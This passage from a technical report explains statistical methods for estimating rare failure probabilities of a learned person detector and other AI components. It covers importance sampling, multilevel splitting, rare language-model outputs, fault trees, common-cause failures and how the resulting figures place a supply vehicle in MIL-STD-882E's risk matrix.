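The supply vehicle's assessor could make such predictions from the same belief, 90% confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵. After 1,000 failure-free encounters, the chance of completing another 1,000 without a failure is at least 96%, even under the least favourable prior. For a 99% chance, the army could allow about 220 more encounters, whereas an assessor who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely could allow only ten. After 10,000 failure-free encounters, the limit for a 99% chance rises to about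 730, but it never exceeds about 1,000 because the initial belief allows a pfd as high as 10⁻⁵.

With 50% initial confidence, the chance of completing the second 1,000 encounters falls from 96% to 82%. The prior therefore matters most in the early stages, when there is the least evidence from operation to correct it, and a safety driver is most useful in those stages. A retrained detector would have to start again with a short stage, unless the army could show that the new version was no worse in the conditions where it would be used. Salako and Muhammad cite later work showing that evidence from operation before a change can strengthen predictions when there is little data from after it. One of those results requires some initial confidence that the software has no faults, which is hard to defend for a person detector.

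## Estimating rare failures by simulation

A simulator can produce encounters that would take years to stage. For the supply vehicle, it would draw an encounter from the operational profile, render the 12 camera frames, run the real detector on them and check whether the stop signal came in time. Nobody has to label the frames, because the simulator already has the person's position. But when failures are rare, counting them in randomly drawn simulations takes an enormous number of runs. Engineers therefore make the simulation produce failures more often and correct the estimate for the resulting bias.

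### The cost of plain simulation

Plain simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, estimates the probability of failure on demand (pfd) as the number of failures divided by the number of runs. If the true value is p and there are N independent runs, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

relative error = √[(1 − p) ÷ (p × N)] ≈ 1 ÷ √(p × N)

A relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. The expected number of failures in N runs is p × N, so a pfd of 10⁻⁶ requires about 10⁸ runs and a pfd of 10⁻⁹ about 10¹¹. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate the same number of runs for 10⁻⁹ in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

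If a realistic encounter takes ten seconds to render, 10⁸ runs would occupy 1,000 computers for about 12 days, and developers would have to repeat them for every retrained version. A 95% upper bound of 10⁻⁶ on the failure probability needs only 3 million runs, if none ends in failure.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling applies the same weights that correct a finished set of real tests, but here the testers choose the test distribution beforehand so that failures are common. They draw encounters from a distribution Q that contains more dangerous cases than the operational profile P, and calculate

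estimated pfd = (1 ÷ N) × Σ F(dᵢ) × P(dᵢ) ÷ Q(dᵢ)

The encounters d₁ to d_N come from Q, and F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the detector fails only on people lying in thick smoke at dusk. One encounter in 100,000 is like this, and the detector fails in 10% of them, so the pfd is 10⁻⁶. The testers draw these encounters half the time and ordinary ones the other half. This makes the dangerous encounters 50,000 times as common as in use, so each failure counts as 1/50,000 of a failure. About 95 of 1,900 runs will fail, giving an estimate of 95 ÷ 50,000 ÷ 1,900, or 10⁻⁶.

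The accuracy follows from a formula that Yang and colleagues derive:

relative error = √{[(1 − r) + χ²] ÷ (r × N)}

Here r is the share of runs that end in failure, and χ² measures how unevenly Q boosts the different ways of failing. In the example, r is 0.05, and χ² is zero because every failure has the same weight. The relative error is therefore 10%. Plain simulation would need 10⁸ runs to achieve the same error.

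The estimate can be far too low if the testers overlook a kind of failure. Suppose the detector also fails on people under a certain camouflage net in ordinary daylight, which happens in four encounters per million. The true pfd is then 5 × 10⁻⁶. The 950 ordinary runs have only a 0.4% chance of including such an encounter. Otherwise, the testers report a pfd of about 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the true value, with an apparent error of 10%.

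The true relative error is about 1,300%. On the rare occasions when the net appears, that one failure has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 10⁻³. The method is still unbiased, meaning that its average estimate over many repetitions is correct, but that is little help to testers who run it once. If Q cannot produce the net, even the average is too low.

Testers cannot tell from the results that their runs have missed a region of failure. Yang and colleagues point out that the effective sample size, which is calculated from the observed weights, can stay high even when whole regions have been missed. Including ordinary runs protects against this only if there are enough of them. The testers would need about 750,000 to have a 95% chance of encountering the net at least once.

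Testers rarely know a good Q in advance, so many methods build it in stages. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits Q to increasingly rare regions until it reaches failure. Its estimates can become less stable when there are several separate failure regions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) uses a mixture of distributions, which can cover several regions at once. This approach gave accurate estimates on test problems with failure probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵, all higher than the 10⁻⁶ in this example.

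### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

The best-known application to driving is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). In its simulated traffic, the surrounding vehicles normally behave like recorded human drivers, but at selected moments a trained neural network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Reweighting the results then gives an estimate of the crash rate in normal traffic.

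Training that network was difficult because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and contains no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore kept only the critical moments in the training data, which removed 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment.

They counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, which in plain simulation means seeing about 30 crashes.

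| Setting | Plain tests | Accelerated tests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Highway test track, real car and virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track, real car and virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

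To check the method, Feng and colleagues compared 3.15 million accelerated tests on the two-lane highway with 234 million plain ones. The crash rates agreed within the precision of the comparison. But at a rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per test, the plain tests produced only about 37 crashes. These were divided among several types, so there were too few to check whether the accelerated tests estimate the rates of the rarest types accurately.

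In one variant, the network learned from traffic it was generating itself. Crashes became more common during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues corrected this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy. They could detect the error because they had a plain estimate to compare with, which testers of a much safer vehicle would not have.

On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles. The trials therefore tested how the car reacted to traffic, but not whether its sensors would detect real vehicles. Detection is the task that matters for the person detector.

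More recent work has moved from research software to commercial systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system and found rare failures where plain simulation found none. One of the methods, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failures. The failures shared a pattern of sensor noise, and knowing this pattern can help engineers repair the system. But finding a failure shows only that the pfd is above zero. Estimating the pfd also requires correct weights and adequate coverage of the other ways to fail.

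### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a chain of less rare events. It needs a score for how close each encounter came to failure. The detector must find the person in at least six of the 12 frames, so a natural score is its sixth-highest confidence that the person is there. If a frame counts as a detection at a confidence of at least 0.5, the component fails when this score is below 0.5.

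The testers then proceed as follows:

1. They run 1,000 encounters drawn from the operational profile and find the level below which the worst 100 scores lie.
2. They discard the other 900 encounters and copy the worst 100 at random until there are 1,000 again.
3. They make small random changes to each copy, for example to the light or the person's posture, and run the detector again. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard rule for accepting or rejecting changes, keeps the copies in the proportions of the operational profile. The testers also reject any change that lifts the score back above the level.
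4. They find the level that separates the worst 100 of the new encounters, and continue until the level reaches 0.5.

If L₁ to L₆ are the levels and s is the score, the estimate is a product of conditional probabilities:

pfd = P(s < L₁) × P(s < L₂ given s < L₁) × … × P(s < L₆ given s < L₅)

With six levels and a probability of 0.1 at each, the pfd is 0.1⁶, or 10⁻⁶. Each level contributes (1 − 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009, to the square of the relative error. The six levels contribute a total of 0.054, so the relative error is √0.054, or about 23%. Plain simulation would need more than 18 million runs for the same accuracy.

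This calculation counts only 6,000 encounters because it assumes that each level starts with 1,000 independent draws from the right distribution. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case*, proved that the estimate is unbiased under such ideal conditions. In practice, the copies start identical and need many changes to become nearly independent, and each change requires another run. With 100 changes per copy, the total is about 500,000 runs. With 1,000 changes, it is about 5 million, and plain simulation would need less than four times as many.

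Splitting can also miss the camouflage net. As smoke thickens, the detector's confidence falls gradually, so the worst encounters at each level lead to worse ones. But if the net makes the confidence collapse suddenly, while similar nets cause no trouble, no intermediate encounter leads to it. Every surviving copy then descends from a smoky encounter, and the estimate is 10⁻⁶ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Repeating the procedure shows how much the estimate varies, but every repetition may miss the net.

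In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. They used 500 properties that the network should satisfy. Exact verification had shown that the network violated 172 of them on at least one input and satisfied the other 328 on every input. Plain simulation with 10¹⁰ random inputs per property missed eight of the 172. Splitting found violations of all 172 and reported none for the other 328.

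A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain simulation. Splitting still required about ten million runs of the network per level, because Webb and colleagues used 10,000 copies and 1,000 changes at each level. That is practical for a tiny network with six inputs, but not for a simulator that takes ten seconds per encounter.

Splitting also matched plain simulation on an image classifier with about two million parameters, wherever failures were common enough to compare the two. The classifier needed more changes per copy than the six-input network, and keeping too large a share of the copies at each level biased the estimates for rarer events. These tests used small, equally likely changes to the pixels of one picture, so they show that splitting can find and measure rare failures in a network, but not how often such failures would occur in use.

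*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, explains these methods and provides code for them. It covers how to search for failures and estimate their probability, as well as formal methods and monitoring during operation. The book is available free as a PDF (JuliaCon, 2025).

### Extrapolating from near misses

Testers can also estimate a failure probability without seeing any failures, by extending the trend in near misses. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters the detector's score falls below 0.9 in 1,000 cases, below 0.8 in 100 and below 0.7 in ten. Each step of 0.1 divides the frequency by ten. If that trend continues, the score falls below 0.6 once in 10,000 encounters and below 0.5 once in 100,000, so the estimated pfd is 10⁻⁵. Without the trend, seeing no failures in 10,000 encounters would support an upper bound of only 3 × 10⁻⁴.

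The difference comes entirely from the assumption that the tail, the rare end of the distribution, continues the same way. Extreme value theory partly justifies this assumption. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three families of curves, just as averages tend towards a bell curve. But the theory applies only far enough into the tail, and we can't tell from the data whether ten encounters below 0.7 are that far in.

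Extrapolation also misses failures that occur without near misses. If people under the camouflage net made up one encounter in 10,000, and the score dropped straight from 0.95 to 0.1 whenever one appeared, the test would have a 37% chance of including none. Extrapolation would then still give a pfd of 10⁻⁵, but the true pfd would be 11 times as high.

### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have tested these methods most directly on language models, because they can run a small model billions of times to obtain a reference value. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used three models, with one, two and four layers. They fed each model random text of a specified kind, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, and asked how often it would rank a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next.

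The reference values came from 4.3 billion random inputs, and the chosen tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only about 65,500 runs, so the token would usually not appear in plain sampling.

Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. The other two extrapolated. The simpler of these fitted a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the top score, but did hardly better than guessing the same probability for every token. The other split the model's internal state for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,500 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and assumed that the two parts were independent.

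Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall, followed by the method of recombined states. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because it works without finding a failure. Their example is a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that leads to a chosen output is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that output as zero. The probability can still be estimated easily by treating the output as random.

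In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and added a form of splitting that operates on the internal states. Importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero, which is especially misleading in a safety claim. Recombining states tended to overestimate the probabilities. Splitting was more accurate on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

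The ranking therefore depended on how Parulekar and Liu penalised errors. Splitting did best or tied for best when they penalised high and low estimates about equally, but recombination beat it when they penalised low estimates much more heavily. An assessor who must not understate a risk might reasonably prefer recombination, even though it is less accurate. The reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

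Yang and colleagues instead kept the prompt fixed and estimated how often a model's random choice of words would lead to a rare output. Their method trains a copy of the model to produce that output often, then reweights the results to estimate the output's probability under the original model. They tested it on more than 300 events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

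The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even including training, at estimating the probability that a given token appears, for probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true value on average. This is accurate enough to distinguish 10⁻⁸ from 10⁻⁵, but not to determine whether a model meets a limit of 10⁻⁸ when its true rate is near that limit.

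Developers may also want to know how bad the worst of many future requests will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured p, the chance that a given request leads to a certain harmful answer, for each request in a small test set. They converted it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of requests with a score above ψ) = a × ψ + b

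Fitting the line means assuming that the tail follows the Gumbel distribution, one of the three families in extreme value theory. Extending the line predicts the highest p in a much larger set. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores. The log-normal curve thus predicted the extremes less well than the line, even though it used every request and the line used only ten. But the line depends heavily on which ten requests happen to be in the test set.

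These forecasts extended to at most a thousand times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues expected the method to work at larger scales, but did not test this. They also did not study future requests from a different distribution, and noted that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their requests to it.

### Whether the simulator reproduces the causes of failure

Testing a language model doesn't require a simulated world, because the testers run the same model that people will use. The person detector is tested in a simulator, so every method described here estimates its failure probability in the simulated world. Suppose the simulator always renders a clean lens, but in real use mud on the lens and a low sun coincide in one encounter in 10,000, and the detector then fails half the time. This adds 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the pfd, which is 50 times the simulated estimate of 10⁻⁶. More simulated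 runs would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the error, because the simulator never renders mud on the lens.

By "unbiased", Feng and colleagues mean that their accelerated tests have the same expected result as plain tests in the same simulated traffic. They modelled moving objects and the shape of the road, but not weather or temporary changes such as road works. *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, a Stanford thesis, states more generally that simulators must adequately capture the variability of the real world.

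To check a simulator, testers can stage real encounters with dummies, record the light, smoke, posture and positions, and rebuild each encounter in the simulator. They then run the same detector on both versions. They should compare the detector's confidence, the distance at which it first finds the person, and its misses. Comparing only the images is not enough, because the differences people notice may not be the ones that affect the detector.

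Testers also need to compare individual encounters, not just averages. Suppose the detector finds the person late in 100 of 1,000 real encounters and in 100 of the 1,000 simulated copies. If 90 of these are the same encounters, the simulator probably reproduces most of the causes. If only 12 are the same, about as many as chance would produce, the matching rates are a coincidence.

Perfect agreement in common cases is weak evidence of agreement in rare ones. If the detector's success or failure is the same in all 1,000 pairs, the 95% upper bound on the rate of disagreement is 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the estimated pfd of 10⁻⁶. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁶ would take about 3 million real encounters. If the detector handled all of them correctly, those encounters would support the claim without simulation.

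A simulator's errors are also likely to be larger in rare cases, because engineers adjust it to recordings that mostly show ordinary conditions. Simulated smoke, for example, may look right only when it is thin. Parulekar and Liu found a similar problem with their splitting method, which drew internal states from a fitted distribution. They traced some of its severe underestimates to errors in that distribution's tail rather than to a lack of sampling. Methods that steer towards failure rely most on the part of a model that is based on the least data. They may also find failures that come from a rendering fault and could never occur on a road, which makes the estimate too high.

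Testers can use the simulator to decide which real tests to run. In the smoke example, the estimate of 10⁻⁶ comes from multiplying how often people lie in thick smoke at dusk by the detector's 10% failure rate in those encounters. Testers can check the failure rate by staging 100 such encounters. If the detector fails in 30 of them instead of the expected 10, the estimated pfd rises to 3 × 10⁻⁶.

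The first number is harder to check. If one encounter in 100,000 is of this kind, measuring that frequency to within 10% would require records of about 10 million real encounters. An assessor will usually have to estimate it from the separate frequencies of smoke, dusk and people lying down, and an assumption about how often they coincide.

Testers can look for failures that a simulator leaves out by rebuilding every real failure and near miss in it, since staging the failures it predicts can't reveal the missing ones. If the detector has the same difficulty in only 18 of 20 rebuilt near misses, the other two point to causes that the simulator lacks, such as mud on the lens. The simulated pfd then omits the contribution of those causes, and more runs can't measure it.

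## From a component's failure probability to a mishap risk

A failure of the person detector does not always cause an injury, because a second device may stop the vehicle or the person may step out of the way. To calculate the probability of a mishap from the detector's probability of failure on demand (pfd), engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to the mishap.

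### Fault trees and backup devices

An analyst puts the mishap at the top of a fault tree and works down to its causes. If several failures must occur together, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities, provided they are independent. If any one failure is enough, the analyst joins them with an OR gate and adds the probabilities, which is accurate when they are small.

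The supply vehicle fails to stop for someone if its brakes fail or receive no stop signal, so these two events are inputs to an OR gate. Suppose the designers allow a missing stop signal a probability of 10⁻⁶ per encounter. If the detector is the only source of the signal, it needs a pfd of 10⁻⁶, and testers need 3.0 million failure-free encounters to show this with 95% confidence.

Now suppose the designers add a radar that can stop the vehicle by itself and fails once in 1,000 encounters. The brakes then receive no signal only if the detector and the radar both fail, which makes this an AND gate. If the two fail independently, a detector with a pfd of 10⁻³ is good enough:

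10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

Showing a pfd of 10⁻³ with 95% confidence takes 2,995 failure-free encounters. The radar needs the same number, and testers can run both devices in the same encounters. But each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the testers can be only 90% confident in the product of the two bounds. They can raise this to 95% by testing each device at 97.5% confidence, which takes 3,688 failure-free encounters.

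### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the radar is no more likely to fail when the detector fails than at other times. They could fail together if mud on the front of the vehicle covers both sensors, if they share a power supply that fails, or if a person lying flat is hard for the camera to recognise and also reflects little of the radar's signal.

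Suppose 1% of the detector's failures have a cause that also defeats the radar, and the radar fails once in 1,000 times in the other 99%. The probability that both fail is then

10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

This is eleven times the target. The table compares some ways of reducing it.

| Design | Probability that both devices fail |
|---|---|
| No common causes | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% of detector failures also defeat the radar | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
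| Same, but the radar otherwise fails once in 10,000 times | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Same, but the detector's pfd is 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1% of detector failures also defeat the radar | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

A better radar hardly reduces the total, because most of it comes from common causes. Retraining the detector helps only if it removes the shared failures too. If retraining removes 90% of all failures but none of the shared ones, the total stays at about 10⁻⁵.

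Testers could try to measure how often the radar fails when the detector has failed. To show that it fails at most once in 1,000 such cases, they would need to observe 2,995 detector failures, with the radar working every time. A detector with a pfd of 10⁻³ would need about 3 million encounters to fail that many times. The radar was included as a backup to avoid that much testing. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with redundant programs.

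It takes less effort to stage more encounters of the kinds in which the detector has failed, such as people lying in thick smoke. If the radar handles 299 of them without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability in such encounters is 1%. Together with a detector pfd of 10⁻³, this supports a claim of about 10⁻⁵ for the probability that both fail. Testers can't get the same evidence by covering the camera in ordinary encounters, because most of those are easy for the radar.

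SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from a US university consortium for systems engineering research, recommends that testers search for failures and try to disprove safety assumptions. Independence is a good assumption to test this way. A single splash of mud that disables both sensors would show that the tree is wrong. However, a search that finds nothing doesn't provide a probability.

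### An aircraft braking system

The calculation can also be reversed to derive a requirement on the learned model from an acceptable failure rate for the whole system. Pai did this for the aircraft braking system that is the source of the person detector's rule of six detections in 12 frames. The derivation covers only the system's warning to pilots that they are approaching a "No Entry" sign, not the braking.

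Pilots must watch for the signs themselves, so the warning is an extra layer of protection and its failure counts as minor. US aviation guidance allows a minor failure condition up to once per 1,000 flight hours. A system that was the only protection against a fatal accident would have to meet a much stricter limit.

In Pai's fault tree, a wrong or missing alert can come from the cockpit warning system, the braking controller, other hardware or the component that contains the neural network. In an earlier safety assessment, Dmitriev and colleagues allowed that component 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight. A flight passes two signs on average, so halving this figure gives a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, but the halving effectively makes it a limit per sign.

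The tree follows normal aviation practice and contains no probabilities for errors in the conventional software, but Pai included one for the network, defined in the same way as the person detector's pfd. Pai also corrected the earlier tree, which had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert system. Even when all the equipment is working, an alert can be missing because the network doesn't recognise the sign.

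The time available determines how many images the component examines. At 30 knots, a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. The system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for examining images.

If misses are independent, the voting rule allows a fairly inaccurate network to meet a strict limit. The component then just meets its limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when the network misses the sign in 12.4% of images. Pai set the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. The network could miss about 17% of images and still meet the limit if the component needed only five detections, and about 8% if it needed seven. Requiring fewer detections also makes false alarms more likely, but Pai left those for later work.

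Dmitriev and colleagues had used a cruder formula to choose five detections and a miss rate of up to 19%. With Pai's formula, that combination gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

As with the person detector's frames, the weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. Suppose glare made the network miss one sign in 100 in every image of that sign, and the network missed the other signs in 9% of their images. It would still meet the 10% requirement for single images, but the component would fail on at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit. Pai therefore requires engineers to verify the finished component with real image sequences, against both the single-image and whole-sign limits.

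The two checks need different amounts of data. Pai calculated that 26,393 independent images would be enough to estimate the miss rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points. About 2,200 approaches, at 12 images each, would supply that many images, but the images would not be independent. Confirming the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ directly, with 95% confidence, takes about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign.

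### Placing the figure in MIL-STD-882E's matrix

A fault tree for the supply vehicle gives a probability per encounter, but the risk matrix needs a probability for a stated exposure. Suppose the vehicle works at busy depots and meets someone in its path every two miles, so that it has 10,000 encounters in its 20,000-mile life. If each encounter has a 10⁻⁶ chance of ending in a fatal collision, the chance of at least one in the vehicle's life is

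1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995

This probability is just under 1%, which is Occasional in the standard's example levels, not Remote. The expected number of collisions is 0.01, exactly the lower limit of the Probable level. The mishap is Catastrophic, so the risk is High at either level. On a quieter route with an encounter every ten miles, the lifetime probability would be about 0.2%, which is still Occasional.

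Other exposures give other levels for the same vehicle:

| Exposure | Encounters | Chance of at least one fatal collision | Probability level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mile | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Improbable | Medium |
| One encounter | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | Remote | Serious |
| One mission | 50 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Remote | Serious |
| Life of one vehicle | 10,000 | 0.00995 | Occasional | High |
| Life of a fleet of 200 | 2 million | 0.86 | Frequent | High |

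The choice affects who must accept the risk. MIL-STD-882E leaves this to the Pentagon's acquisition instruction, DoDI 5000.02. Under the 2015 edition, the military service's acquisition executive accepted High risks, the program executive officer (who oversees several programs) accepted Serious risks, and the program manager accepted lower risks. The program manager could therefore accept the risk alone if the figure were per mile, but if it were for a vehicle's life, the decision would go to the acquisition executive, one of the service's most senior officials, and the users' representative would have to concur.

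The wording of the levels supports using the longer exposures. The Department of Defense describes each level for both the life of an individual item and a fleet, whose size the program should define. A mishap is Improbable if an item's users can assume it won't happen in the item's life and it is unlikely even in the fleet. That level fits poorly when two deaths are expected in the fleet.

A short exposure is appropriate when the decision covers a short period. The standard provides for separate risk assessments of events such as tests and demonstrations. A trial with 500 encounters would have a 5 × 10⁻⁴ chance of a fatal collision, so its risk would be Serious even though the vehicle's lifetime risk is High.

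The lifetime risk would fall to Serious if the collision probability were below 10⁻⁷ per encounter, and to Medium if it were below 10⁻¹⁰. People can sometimes step out of the way of a vehicle that doesn't stop. If 95% of them did, the collision probability would fall to 5 × 10⁻⁸ per encounter and 5 × 10⁻⁴ over the vehicle's life. But the 95% would have to apply to the encounters in which both the detector and the radar fail, and many of those may involve people who are lying down and can't get out of the way.

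If common causes raise the rate at which the detector and radar fail together to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, the lifetime probability of a mishap is about 10%, which is Frequent. The standard's example criteria for software defects don't reflect this increase, because they count the remaining safeguards. With one working radar behind the detector, they rate the defect Serious whether the two devices fail together once or eleven times in a million encounters.

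The matrix also has no place for a confidence level. The official who accepts the risk should therefore see the assumptions behind the 10⁻⁶, including independence, next to the risk level.

### Whether software should have a figure in the tree

Many safety engineers would not assign the detector a failure probability such as 10⁻³. Some rely only on the level of rigor, which is the amount of analysis and testing that MIL-STD-882E requires. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) lists lessons from the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, including that probabilistic methods do not guarantee safety and that reliable software is not necessarily safe. For example, a detector could recognise every person correctly and still contribute to a mishap by stopping the vehicle on a railway crossing.

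This is a good reason not to treat the detector's pfd as the risk of the whole vehicle, but a weaker reason to leave the pfd out of the tree, because the vehicle can kill someone the detector misses.

Relying on rigor alone is also difficult when the required tasks don't suit the software. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021), Nagy and Sivapragasam of the US Navy judge that the code analysis required at index 1 is probably impossible to complete for a learned function. They recommend giving such functions less control, which can move the index from 1 to 2 and remove the need for code analysis.

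They developed their advice on an invented system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages, and handing one to the wrong person is a Catastrophic mishap. They advise developers to first justify using machine learning instead of conventional code, then explain whether a person or a conventional device could check the result. If neither can, developers should document the function's weaknesses, including its expected success rate, and whether outsiders will review the data. A pfd estimated by testing would fit in that record. Their approach still depends on safeguards that don't fail together with the learned function, so common-cause failures remain a problem.

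Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes the US Army Aviation and Missile Command's plans to revise its criteria for software control and the level of rigor for AI, and to add system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). In STPA, analysts map who or what controls each action, then ask whether the action could be unsafe if it were missing, present when it should not be, badly timed, or too long or short.

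For the supply vehicle, these questions would reveal dangers that a fault tree built around failures to detect people leaves out. The vehicle might release its brakes while someone is still in front of it, or brake suddenly with a truck close behind. STPA can help analysts add such events to a fault tree, but it doesn't estimate their probabilities. Mutuel calls methods of this kind a way forward but not a complete solution.

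A draft revision of MIL-STD-882E from January 2021 included a criticality matrix and index for AI, but according to Green both were unfinished.

#### Assuming that the software always fails

Another approach gives the software a failure probability of 1 in the fault tree. A 2010 Pentagon handbook requires this value when "no supporting analysis or assurance rationale is provided". *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) uses it to check how much control a program has. If the mishap becomes certain when the software fails, the software belongs in category 1. If the mishap's probability is between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁸, the software probably belongs in category 2, and if it is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹², probably in category 3.

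These ranges are rough and depend on Smith's assumptions that hardware fails with probability 10⁻⁴ and operators with probability 10⁻³. One example for category 2 and one for category 3 both give 10⁻⁸, because each combines the software with two hardware safeguards.

Smith also built a tree for an imaginary launcher. With the probability of every software and firmware failure set to 1, the probability of an accidental launch was 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. Lowering the probability of each software failure to 0.1 reduced it to 3.77 × 10⁻¹², a factor of about 270,000. A drop this large suggests that the tree multiplies the probabilities of five or six software failures as if the failures were independent. A single fault might cause several of them together, so relying on the lower figure would require strong evidence about common causes.

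For the supply vehicle, setting the detector's failure probability to 1 leaves only the radar, so the probability of no stop signal is 10⁻³ per encounter. This bound holds whatever causes of failure the two devices share, because they can't fail together more often than the radar fails. But it doesn't count the thousands of people the detector finds, so it can reach 10⁻⁶ only if the radar's own failure probability is that low.

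#### Adding tested figures

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues for using realistic reliability figures where testing can support them. Ashmore worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. British defence projects must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, and a misleading figure for software can lead them to focus that effort on the wrong part of a system.

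Ashmore's example is a system that fails if software A and mechanical part B both fail, or if part C fails. B fails with probability 10⁻² and C with probability 10⁻⁵. Some analysts give the software an implausibly low failure probability, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the only part worth improving. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, A and B fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as C, so improving them should take priority.

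Assuming that the software always fails causes a similar distortion. A and B together would then appear to fail with probability 10⁻², and the engineers might spend their whole budget on B. Ashmore thought that knowing the software's reliability to within a factor of ten would be enough for useful decisions.

Some programs are small enough to test on every input. Ashmore's team could run 320 tests per second on each processor core. At that speed, 32 cores would need less than four hours to try all 134 million inputs of a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags. A camera image has far too many possible values, so the person detector's failure probability has to be estimated by random sampling. Ashmore accepted that many programs would not suit either method, and therefore did not expect standards to require such figures.

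In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) proposed calculating the rate of a hazard from an upper bound on a learned model's error rate. They hoped to use generalisation bounds, which combine a model's error on known data with a measure of its complexity to give an upper limit on its error on new inputs. They conceded that such bounds were still orders of magnitude away from measured errors. A bound from fresh, randomly drawn encounters is much more useful for a target like 10⁻³. Kaindl and Kramer also noted that analysts must add the chance that the computer running the model breaks down.

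A tested figure is most defensible as an addition to the required tasks. Analysts can calculate the tree twice, once with the tested figure and once with a value of 1 in its place. For the supply vehicle, the results are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ if the devices fail independently. The official who accepts the risk can then see that the 1,000-fold difference depends on the detector's tests and on the assumption of independence.

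### Fuzes and nuclear weapons

US weapons standards already set limits that nobody can confirm by testing alone. *MIL-STD-1316E*, the US military's safety standard for fuzes, allows the safety system to fail in at most one in a million fuzes before the arming sequence is meant to start. For munitions fired from a tube, it allows at most one fuze in 10,000 to arm before leaving the tube. Designers must calculate these rates and then verify them by test and analysis "to the extent practical".

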